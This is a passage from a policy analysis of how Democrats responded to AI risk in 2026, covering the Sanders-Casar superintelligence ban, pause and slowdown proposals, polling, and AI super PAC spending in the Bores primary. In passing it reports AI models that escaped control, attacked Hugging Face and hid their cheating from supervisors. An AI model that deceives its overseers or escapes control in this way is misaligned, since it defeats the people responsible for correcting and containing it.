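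The sample is large and covers people who were not in the news in September. Buttigieg and Harris hold no office, so they put out no official releases, but they post on X. Upswing found that both of them, along with Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez and Ossoff, had talked more about AI in recent months.

But the main figures cover technology as a whole. The mentions were most concentrated on data centers and on banning phones in schools, and phone bans aren't about AI. The figures therefore can't show how much more often these politicians talked about loss of control or extinction. They may have talked about those risks far more than before, but so rarely to begin with that the increase hardly affected the total.

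Growth rates can also mislead without the starting figure. A near-quadrupling of technology's share of posts could be a rise from 1% to almost 4% or from 5% to almost 20%, and those would be very different campaigns.

Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates for regulating technology, commissioned the study and benefits if politicians believe that their rivals are all taking up the issue. That interest may have influenced the decision to count technology so broadly, though it is no reason to think Upswing miscounted. Rishi Bharwani, Reset Tech's US director, said Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on AI, a claim about voters that a count of politicians' posts cannot support.

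The study is also poor evidence for a sudden race in September. Only about the last five weeks of its material came after Coxon resigned, and a steady rise since January could produce the same totals as a jump at the end. Bharwani said that AI regulation had gone from a low priority to a top issue over six months, which would put the start of that shift in about April.

### Older policies, stronger language

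Democrats had been arguing about AI for even longer. Axios's *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, published in December 2025, described possible candidates already taking clashing positions. One side wanted the party to embrace AI to beat China and win the jobs that come with data centers.

That side had become much quieter by the autumn of 2026, probably more because of local anger about data centers than because of Coxon. Shapiro and Pritzker had turned against the projects before Coxon resigned. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, Booker's endorsement, Kelly's fund and the Illinois audit law also came before September.

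The alarm mostly changed how possible candidates explained what they wanted. When Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he said that guardrails could "benefit both industry and the public," and that without them a few companies would push the "costs and detriment" of AI onto ordinary people. He used nearly the same two sentences in his article of 30 September, but changed "the public" to "humanity" and "detriment" to "danger."

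Some proposals did go further. Buttigieg and Khanna asked for a federal regulator that could keep a product off the market, and Pritzker added international negotiations to what he had wanted in July. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the party was still working out what to offer voters. On 13 November, two months after Obama asked for a clear plan, a Democratic political group began an effort to find ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

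## Who wanted a pause in AI development, and why did most possible candidates hold back?

Democrats disagreed most sharply over whether AI developers should be required to pause their work. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted Congress to order a pause. So did Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Most possible presidential candidates wanted rules that would let development continue.

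### From a letter to a bill

Sanders first asked the companies to stop voluntarily. In a letter of 10 August to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sanders (2026) quoted their companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, if its safety procedures could not keep up with them. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises about AI that reached a "critical" threshold. Sanders wrote that these conditions had been met, but did not say how long the companies should stop or what would allow them to start again.

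The promises were weaker than the letter suggests, because each company judges for itself whether its models have crossed the threshold. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. These events are good reasons for alarm, but they don't show that any model met the companies' definitions of "critical."

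On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would replace the request with an order, and they introduced it on 23 September. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reported that Casar had complained earlier in the year that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and had urged them to become "AI populists." *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives in Congress saw the bill as a top priority for the party's possible presidential candidates too. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

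### What would stop, and until when?

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that level, so the pause would apply to every frontier model and many less capable ones. Casar said it would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

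The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend largely on the president, who would choose the department's leaders. An administration that disliked the pause could rush out weak rules to end it, while a Senate fight over who should run the department could prolong it for years.

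After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The phrase usually means the government dissolves the company.

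The permanent ban is harder to interpret than the pause. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most mental work. If he was right, the summary's definition might have made Astra illegal. According to Stan, the bill they introduced used a somewhat narrower definition, which covered only systems that beat people in most domains or tasks.

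But the ban also covers "precursor characteristics," which include the ability to deceive humans. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out. A strict regulator could conclude that the ban already applied to those models.

### How a pause differs from a slowdown or a moratorium

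In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Companies would keep building more capable models but take longer over each one. Sanders rejected this when he introduced the bill, saying that a driver heading for a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas pedal."

A slowdown costs companies less than a pause, but someone has to decide how much to slow development. A pause is easier to define because a company is either training a model above the threshold or it isn't.

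A moratorium on data centers would stop construction but not training. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders had introduced in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the wealth from AI with workers, and protecting electricity bills and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led the effort in the House. One of those laws would also have to lift the moratorium expressly, which makes it harder to end than the pause, which could end without a second vote in Congress.

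The sponsors blurred the difference between a moratorium on data centers and a pause in AI development by presenting the moratorium as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A politician could easily support one and not the other, and Ocasio-Cortez's answer in August left open whether she supported both.

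### What the possible candidates told Axios

Before Sanders's bill existed, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates whether they supported his August call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." None embraced the idea, but almost none criticized it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

Rahm Emanuel came closest to criticizing a pause. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. He said the real question was how to use the time to plan for America's energy needs, which suggests he was thinking about data centers rather than AI escaping human control.

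Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill and declined to comment on halting AI development. Representative Ro Khanna of California supported a pause in data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. His only response to Sanders's request was that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that its development should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical on AI. The offices of Senators Mark Kelly, Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker responded with the senators' positions on data centers.

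Some of this caution is understandable, because Sanders's letter gave no length for the pause and no way to end it. A candidate who endorsed the letter in August could not have explained what the pause would involve. The September bill included those details. After Amodei's essay followed, candidates who wanted to ask for less than Sanders did could cite a respected executive.

After the essay, several possible candidates moved toward stronger regulation. Pete Buttigieg wanted oversight like that of aviation, and on 22 September Wes Moore announced his own plan to regulate AI. The next day, when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." None of the three called for a pause in these statements. Senator Chris Murphy had ruled one out fairly clearly before the essay. Beeton quoted him as wanting a system that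 "allows the research to continue."

Outside the group of possible presidential candidates, Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee, backed Sanders's pause. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, asked for a slowdown.

### The case for stopping

Supporters of a pause cite the AI companies' own admissions. Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders say they are losing control of AI, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. He feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar called the most advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck." His comparison is fair with respect to federal law, which doesn't require a permit for a frontier model, whereas a food truck generally needs one before it opens.

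Some people who build AI agreed. Speaking for himself, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill.

These endorsements show that some insiders share the fear, but they don't show how common it is. The July letter had far more signatures, from more than 1,100 AI company employees, but by Sanders's own description its signers asked for less. They wanted the international community to create a "pause button" but didn't ask anyone to press it immediately.

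Supporters also had good reason to want a law rather than a voluntary pause. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. Altman announced in August 2026 that OpenAI had temporarily paused some training, but a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. Casar said that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

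### Would China stop, and how would anyone know?

Few possible candidates explained their silence, so their reasons are partly guesswork. They certainly had to consider Trump's argument that China would overtake America if America stopped developing AI, and Axios had asked them about it. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

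Sanders answered that President Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he told the AP. The comparison supports negotiating with China, but not stopping first. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 that both countries would destroy their medium-range missiles, and Reagan did not give his up before the treaty was signed. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, American companies would stop as soon as it became law, and the government would pursue an agreement afterward.

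According to the findings in Sanders's March bill, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The risk of the United States pausing first depends on how far ahead it is. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that it was leading China "by a lot." If he was right, a short pause would be less risky than his own argument implies, though a pause with no deadline might last longer.

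Sanders's March bill would also use export controls to hold other countries back, banning the sale of computer chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban might slow China, though China also makes its own chips, and it would apply to American allies too.

A treaty would also need verification. Computers that train a forbidden model look the same as computers that answer customers' questions, so an inspector would need access to the companies' records or to the chips themselves. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called in early September for an "enforceable" and "verifiable" deal with China, but he declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban and preferred "a more measured approach."

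The bill's threshold also makes enforcement abroad harder. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could perform 10^25 operations in about a month if they ran at 40% of their top speed. A country could hide that many chips much more easily than one of the giant data centers companies now use. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, but it would let more powerful models through.

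The problem is smaller inside the United States, where the new department would monitor frontier models at every stage and employees would have a strong reason to report a secret project if they could go to prison for working on it. Sanders and Casar had no comparable answer for China beyond the agreement they hoped to reach.

### Jobs, investment and campaign money

Some governors had spent years attracting the industry that a pause would hurt. Until a few months before February 2026, JB Pritzker, Josh Shapiro and Moore were offering tax breaks and other benefits to lure data centers to their states, according to Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). The projects were expected to create jobs, and they pleased both the construction unions and Silicon Valley. Companies could still build data centers during a pause on new models, but they might cancel some projects if they could not train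 those models there.

Casar replied that AI companies were the larger threat to jobs. In an interview quoted by ScheerPost (2026), a progressive news site, he accused them of wanting to eliminate a great many jobs. In August he had introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

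His reply is only partly convincing, because the two groups of workers are different. An electrician who loses a data center contract this year gains nothing from a law that might save an accountant's job later. A pause would also leave existing models in use, and employers could keep replacing people with them. But Casar's tax would help in a way that the pause would not, and a candidate could support the tax alone.

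The industry's money was another reason for caution. Leading the Future, a super PAC financed by AI investors and executives, spent more than $1 million each supporting Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate in Utah, and Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. It could also pay for attacks. The industry had already spent heavily against Alex Bores over a safety bill, which threatened it much less than a pause would.

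Casar thought standing up to the companies would win Democrats votes, even if it lost them some of the industry's money. He claimed that more than 75% of Americans wanted "sensible AI regulations." But people who want sensible regulations may not want development to stop, so this figure supports Shapiro's middle course better than it supports Casar's own bill.

Adam Carlson, the progressive pollster, guessed that the possible candidates were waiting for the midterm results. Waiting had worked for them on data centers. Most Democrats who were asked about Sanders's proposed data center moratorium in late 2025 rejected it, but by August 2026 candidates in both parties were calling for pauses in their states. New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. Support for a pause on AI models could grow in the same way, although training is less visible to voters than data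 centers are.

### Would audits and kill switches be enough?

The alternatives vary widely in strength. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish guidelines on how organizations can use AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore the guidelines.

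Transparency helps outsiders learn what has gone wrong, but Casar had already asked companies for it. On 10 August, he and 31 other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI for more information about the July attack, and he led a similar letter to Anthropic. Both companies answered in part. On 2 September, the day before he announced the ban, Casar said neither had been open enough, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Press Releases*. A law that forced companies to answer would work better than a letter, but it would still mostly reveal dangers after they had appeared.

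Inspections of test environments might have prevented the July attack, and a tested shutdown procedure could limit the damage from a similar escape. A pause on all advanced AI seems excessive for such dangers if the government can make companies improve their security.

But the people who most wanted a pause were worried about superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger had admitted that nobody yet had a plan to align it. Audits and a kill switch would not provide one. California's proposed cap on AI that improves itself would address this danger more directly, because it would limit how fast the problem grows.

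Khanna's idea of a federal agency with the power to refuse certification comes closer to a pause too, and it resembles what Sanders and Casar wanted after the pause. Their main disagreement is that Khanna would let companies keep training during the months or years it would take to build the agency. That would leave a serious gap if Amodei was right to fear a much worse attack within 6 to 12 months.

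A pause would not solve alignment either, so Emanuel's question still needs an answer. The Sanders-Casar pause would end when a department finished its rules, which could happen long before anyone knew how to control superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had supported a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. That condition suits the danger better, but nobody knows when scientists would reach such a consensus. After the Sanders-Casar pause ended, protection would depend on the bill's permanent ban, which would need a much clearer definition of superintelligence.

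Possible candidates who rejected a pause could still address the larger fear by supporting licensing that covers AI training, as Buttigieg's comparison with nuclear energy implies. The laws that Newsom and Pritzker signed do not give their states the power to require such licenses.

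## Did voters share the alarm?

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before September 2026, and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, pollsters found that a clear majority thought the technology was developing too fast. The polls are much better evidence of this worry than of how people would vote, because people can worry about AI without supporting any particular law, and can support a law without choosing a candidate because of it.

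### The June figures behind the AP's report

Colvin cited two Pew Research Center analyses published that week. The first, from 16 September, found that Democrats were now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. The second, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), was published on 17 September and covered 37 countries. Colvin linked to it for her figure on job losses.

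The jobs figure probably came from the same June poll, although Colvin credited it to "another" one. The Pew Research Center's (2026) question sheet has both questions in a single survey of 3,488 adults, which ran from 22 to 28 June with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

In June, 52% of people told Pew they were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life," while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned had risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, during ChatGPT's first months. Nationally, it then stayed almost level for the three years before the attack on Hugging Face, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

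Pew did find a rise in the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, from 64% in August 2024 to 71%. Only 5% expected more jobs. Other pollsters had found much the same before September, including Quinnipiac University Poll, whose *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs.

Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs within the next 10 years, up from 73% a year earlier. Pew's share was lower even though it asked about 20 years, probably because the pollsters asked the question differently. Pew let people answer "not sure," and 14% did. Among the rest, about 83% expected fewer jobs.

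Lippert's report found that people in many countries expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, so American party politics can't be the main reason for this worry, though they may still influence which Americans worry most.

### When Democrats overtook Republicans

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025), a technology newsletter. By June 2025 the gap had closed. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults that month and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean toward. A one-point difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size, so Democrats became the more worried party at some point between June 2025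 and June 2026.

Pew's totals support Colvin's claim that Democrats had grown more alarmed and Republicans less so. The two groups are roughly equal in size, so if 52% of all adults were worried in 2023 and the parties were 15 points apart, about 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats must have been worried. Two years later both were at about 50%, and the national figure had hardly changed.

Polls by Gallup and Fox News suggest that Republicans' long decline in worry about AI may have ended by 2026. Gallup found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, more than any other group's. Fox News found 66% of registered voters concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023. Concern rose "across the board," though Democrats were among the groups with the largest increases. Both pollsters asked different questions from Pew's,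 so their results don't contradict Pew's.

The change of president is the most obvious explanation for the switch, since Trump made AI a national project in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on the Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies by reputation. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about the same way in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' views had become more positive and Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them. That description may exaggerate the gap in attitudes to the technology itself, because 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

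Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to a survey from 17 to 23 February reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Democrats have usually favored regulation more than Republicans have, so many of them were probably thinking of who was running the government.

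Age may also be a factor. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. In recent presidential elections, younger voters have leaned Democratic and people in late middle age have leaned Republican, so the changes by age and by party could partly reflect the same shift.

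Whatever caused the gap came before the events of the summer, so Trump's "hoax" posts in September could not have created it, though they might have widened it.

### The polls after Coxon's resignation

The polling company YouGov surveyed Americans for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. The survey began ten days after Coxon's post, four days after Trump called the danger a hoax, and on the day Colvin's article appeared. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

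Mills and Curi summarized the same poll, of nearly 1,500 voters, by writing that most Americans "across the political spectrum" took the risks of harm seriously. Fewer than a third of Republicans chose "very serious," so a Republican majority must include people who gave a milder answer. The summary is accurate, because a person who thinks a risk is somewhat serious does take it seriously, but it leaves out a 24-point gap between the parties in how strongly people felt.

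A larger poll followed within a week. The AP and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Some 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast.

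The Republican figure is more surprising because, two weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. They were closer on this point to Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan who had asked for a slowdown, than to Trump.

Coxon and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can't have caused much of that, though. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 9 to 11 May, before the attack on Hugging Face, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and 51% were pessimistic about its long-term effect on society, compared with 25% who were optimistic. YouGov's September headline about concerns "rising quickly" is better evidence that the summer's events had some effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the July attack or months of news about jobs.

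The party splits look like this:

| Dates | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | Pessimistic about AI's long-term impact | 59% | 46% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

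The four polls asked different questions, so the increase in the gap from 1 point to more than 20 doesn't reliably measure a change in opinion. Only people with strong feelings choose "very serious," and that kind of answer is the most likely to separate the parties. To measure how much the September alarm widened the gap, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it. The table shows that Democrats were well ahead in every poll from 2026, so Colvin was right about the direction and right to add that it was early.

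These questions, like the Pew questions that Colvin cited, were not about extinction or loss of control. A person could call AI's risks very serious while thinking of fake videos, lost jobs or children using chatbots. The polls therefore show that many voters were worried at the same time as Coxon, but not that they were worried about the same thing.

### What both parties' voters want

The poll question closest to the subject of loss of control came from AP-NORC. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and just as many wanted that approach to protect American workers. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave these answers.

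Tech Brew reported that earlier polls had found similar agreement between the parties, citing the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, YouGov for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the AI Policy Institute. The AI Policy Institute favors stricter rules, so its results deserve a little more caution, but the two universities' polls had similar findings.

The agreement between the parties is consistent with the divide Colvin described. Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on the pace of AI, but majorities of both were on the same side. Colvin described the gap between the parties, whereas people who stress agreement point to the majorities in both.

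Pew and the AP and NORC also asked different kinds of questions. Pew asked how AI makes people feel, which can easily depend on how they feel about the president who promotes it. The AP and NORC asked what the government should try to achieve. A Republican who is excited about AI can still want humans to stay in control of it.

But broad agreement on a goal is weak evidence of support for any particular rule. People who called human control important could still support the kill switch that Gavin Newsom had asked experts to study, the pause that Bernie Sanders wanted, or Trump's claim that the government already has enough power over these companies. Similar shares of both parties also thought the government should make promoting technological innovation a high priority, and strict rules might slow innovation. Respondents did not have to choose between the two goals.

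The same caution applies to the 64% who thought AI was developing too quickly. Sanders could cite them to support a pause, and Amodei to support a slowdown. Some may have wanted neither, since a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it.

In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how much weight to give environmental harm and competition with other countries than about human control. Trump's main argument against slowing down, the race with China, therefore relied on one of the few goals on which the two parties' voters differed. If Congress debated a bill in detail and opponents warned that it would help China, the agreement on human control might not last.

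Some Republican politicians evidently thought their voters wanted more than Trump was offering. Mills and Curi described the party as caught between a worried base and a president who had embraced the industry, and named Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as one of the loudest voices on state regulation.

### Which party do voters trust with AI?

Neither party had a clear advantage in public trust on AI, even though Democrats were more worried about it and Trump was calling the danger a hoax. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither.

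In Axios, Mills and Curi reported a better result for Democrats. Likely voters in the September YouGov poll trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI, though the article did not give the size of the lead. Likely voters follow politics more closely than adults overall, so they may be more willing to name a party.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April which party would handle AI better. Democrats led by 51% to 46%, again within the margin of error. Almost everyone picked a party, but many might have said "neither" if a pollster had suggested it. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

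Democrats thus had at most a small lead on AI as of September, which gives little support to the claim by Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech that they were taking a meaningful advantage. Pew's July report shows larger leads on other issues, with Democrats ahead by 14 points on healthcare and the environment and Republicans ahead by the same margin on crime, 43% to 29%.

Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. About four in ten Americans are Republicans or lean Republican, so he can't have had the approval of all of them. The last interviews took place on 28 September, the day before he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, so the figure doesn't reflect any approval he may have gained from that.

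Trump's weakness on AI did not automatically help Democrats, because voters who doubted him had little reason to switch if they thought Democrats had no answer. This fits the complaints in August that the party lacked a plan. Possible presidential candidates also had a reason to hurry, because so many voters had not yet made up their minds about either party.

### Would AI change anyone's vote?

People answering a poll about AI spend several minutes thinking about it, which an election doesn't require. To learn whether AI could decide a vote, pollsters need to compare it with other concerns, and in those comparisons it looked much less important. Mills and Curi wrote at the end of October, four days before the midterms, that the economy still mattered most to voters.

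They added that AI was becoming part of how people talked about money. In YouGov's May poll, 56% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Someone with this worry might name "the economy" as the most important issue even if they were thinking partly of AI, so a ranking of issues could make AI look less important to voters than it is.

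This helps Mark Kelly, who proposed a fund for workers, more than it helps politicians who talk mainly about catastrophe. The fear of losing work was widespread before the September alarm, had grown since 2024, and concerns a subject that voters already put first. The advantage may be limited, though, because Fox News found that voters were less worried about AI taking their own jobs than about its overall influence.

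Partisan loyalty also limits the effect. In the April Fox News poll, 13% of Republicans thought Democrats would handle AI better. Even if all of them still thought so in November, most would have had other reasons to stay with their party. Worry about AI was also highest among Democrats, who were already likely to vote for Democratic candidates. AI might matter more to them in a presidential primary, where they can't choose by party.

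## Did AI risk matter in the November congressional races?

AI's gravest risks were a minor subject in most of the congressional races of 3 November 2026. Data centers got far more attention, and voters sided against them nearly everywhere they had the chance. Colvin had noticed this difference in September and attributed many local candidates' silence partly to fear of the kind of spending Alex Bores had faced in New York. She named no candidate who had kept quiet for that reason, but Bores's June primary made the fear plausible.

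### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, once worked as an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company. He successfully pushed for the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. From 1 January 2027, the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

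Bores then ran for the House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. He wanted Congress to pass more safety rules for AI development, chatbots and data centers. Leading the Future, the super PAC network financed by AI investors and executives, made him its first target and released an ad against him in late 2025.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, so it had reason to oppose both Bores's law and his plans for Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

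### Who spent more on the race?

Colvin wrote that AI companies spent millions to defeat Bores. That is roughly right, though much of the money came from individual investors and executives. But Colvin left out the larger sum that other AI donors spent to elect him. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses Federal Election Commission filings, shows that Bores's supporters had already outspent his opponents by early June. Rogelberg (2026) gave much higher totals after the vote in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

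| Count | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $19 million | $8 million |
| Stan, 5 November | about $15 million | more than $8.1 million |

The two later counts differ mainly because Stan included only Public First on Bores's side, while Rogelberg also included other groups that favor AI safety rules. The crypto investor Chris Larsen launched one of them, You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million. On either count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one.

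The race also accounted for a large share of the industry's political spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in the commission's records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores.

Employees of AI companies did not always agree with their bosses. By early June, Bores had received 21 contributions worth $57,500 from people at OpenAI, while OpenAI's president was financing the campaign against him. He had also received 56 contributions worth $186,000 from people at Anthropic.

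### Why did Bores lose?

Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies whose allies had spent heavily on the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, so voters did not reject it. Leading the Future kept the candidate it had targeted out of Congress, but the winner promised much the same policy.

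It is also unclear whether Leading the Future's ads decided the result. Rogelberg noted that Lasher was the favorite and was helped by $10 million from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent. AI may not have been on many voters' minds either. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

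Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. But that polling dates from more than six months before the primary, when most voters had probably not heard of any of the candidates. The money spent for Bores could explain his rise just as well. In a race that close, $8 million of attacks might also have lost him the few thousand votes he needed.

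Other politicians could still draw a lesson from the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said super PACs spend partly to warn politicians that they will become targets if they push for regulation without the industry's input. A candidate in a close race might avoid the issue without knowing whether $8 million of ads would work. But Public First was signaling that it would defend politicians who led on the issue. Fear of Leading the Future can therefore only partly explain why so many candidates kept quiet, and low interest among voters is a simpler explanation.

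Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, ignored the threat and also won in June. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he made an issue of AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic."

### Who Decides

In September Bores launched Who Decides, an advocacy group that aims to influence how the Democratic Party responds to AI. He told Fortune that the range of policies people would consider was wide open, and that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs" (Gioino, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, 2026).

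Bores told Colvin that he was encouraged by a "vibe shift" among governors, who seemed to be moving away from asking Washington to act and toward working on their own rules. This describes Gavin Newsom of California better than Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, whose speech that week mostly asked for federal rules.

Bores was about to leave the Assembly, so he would have no vote on these rules. But he had written a law that passed and then kept his reputation through a very expensive campaign, which made him a useful adviser to Democrats who wanted to do the same.

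### The attacks that mostly never came

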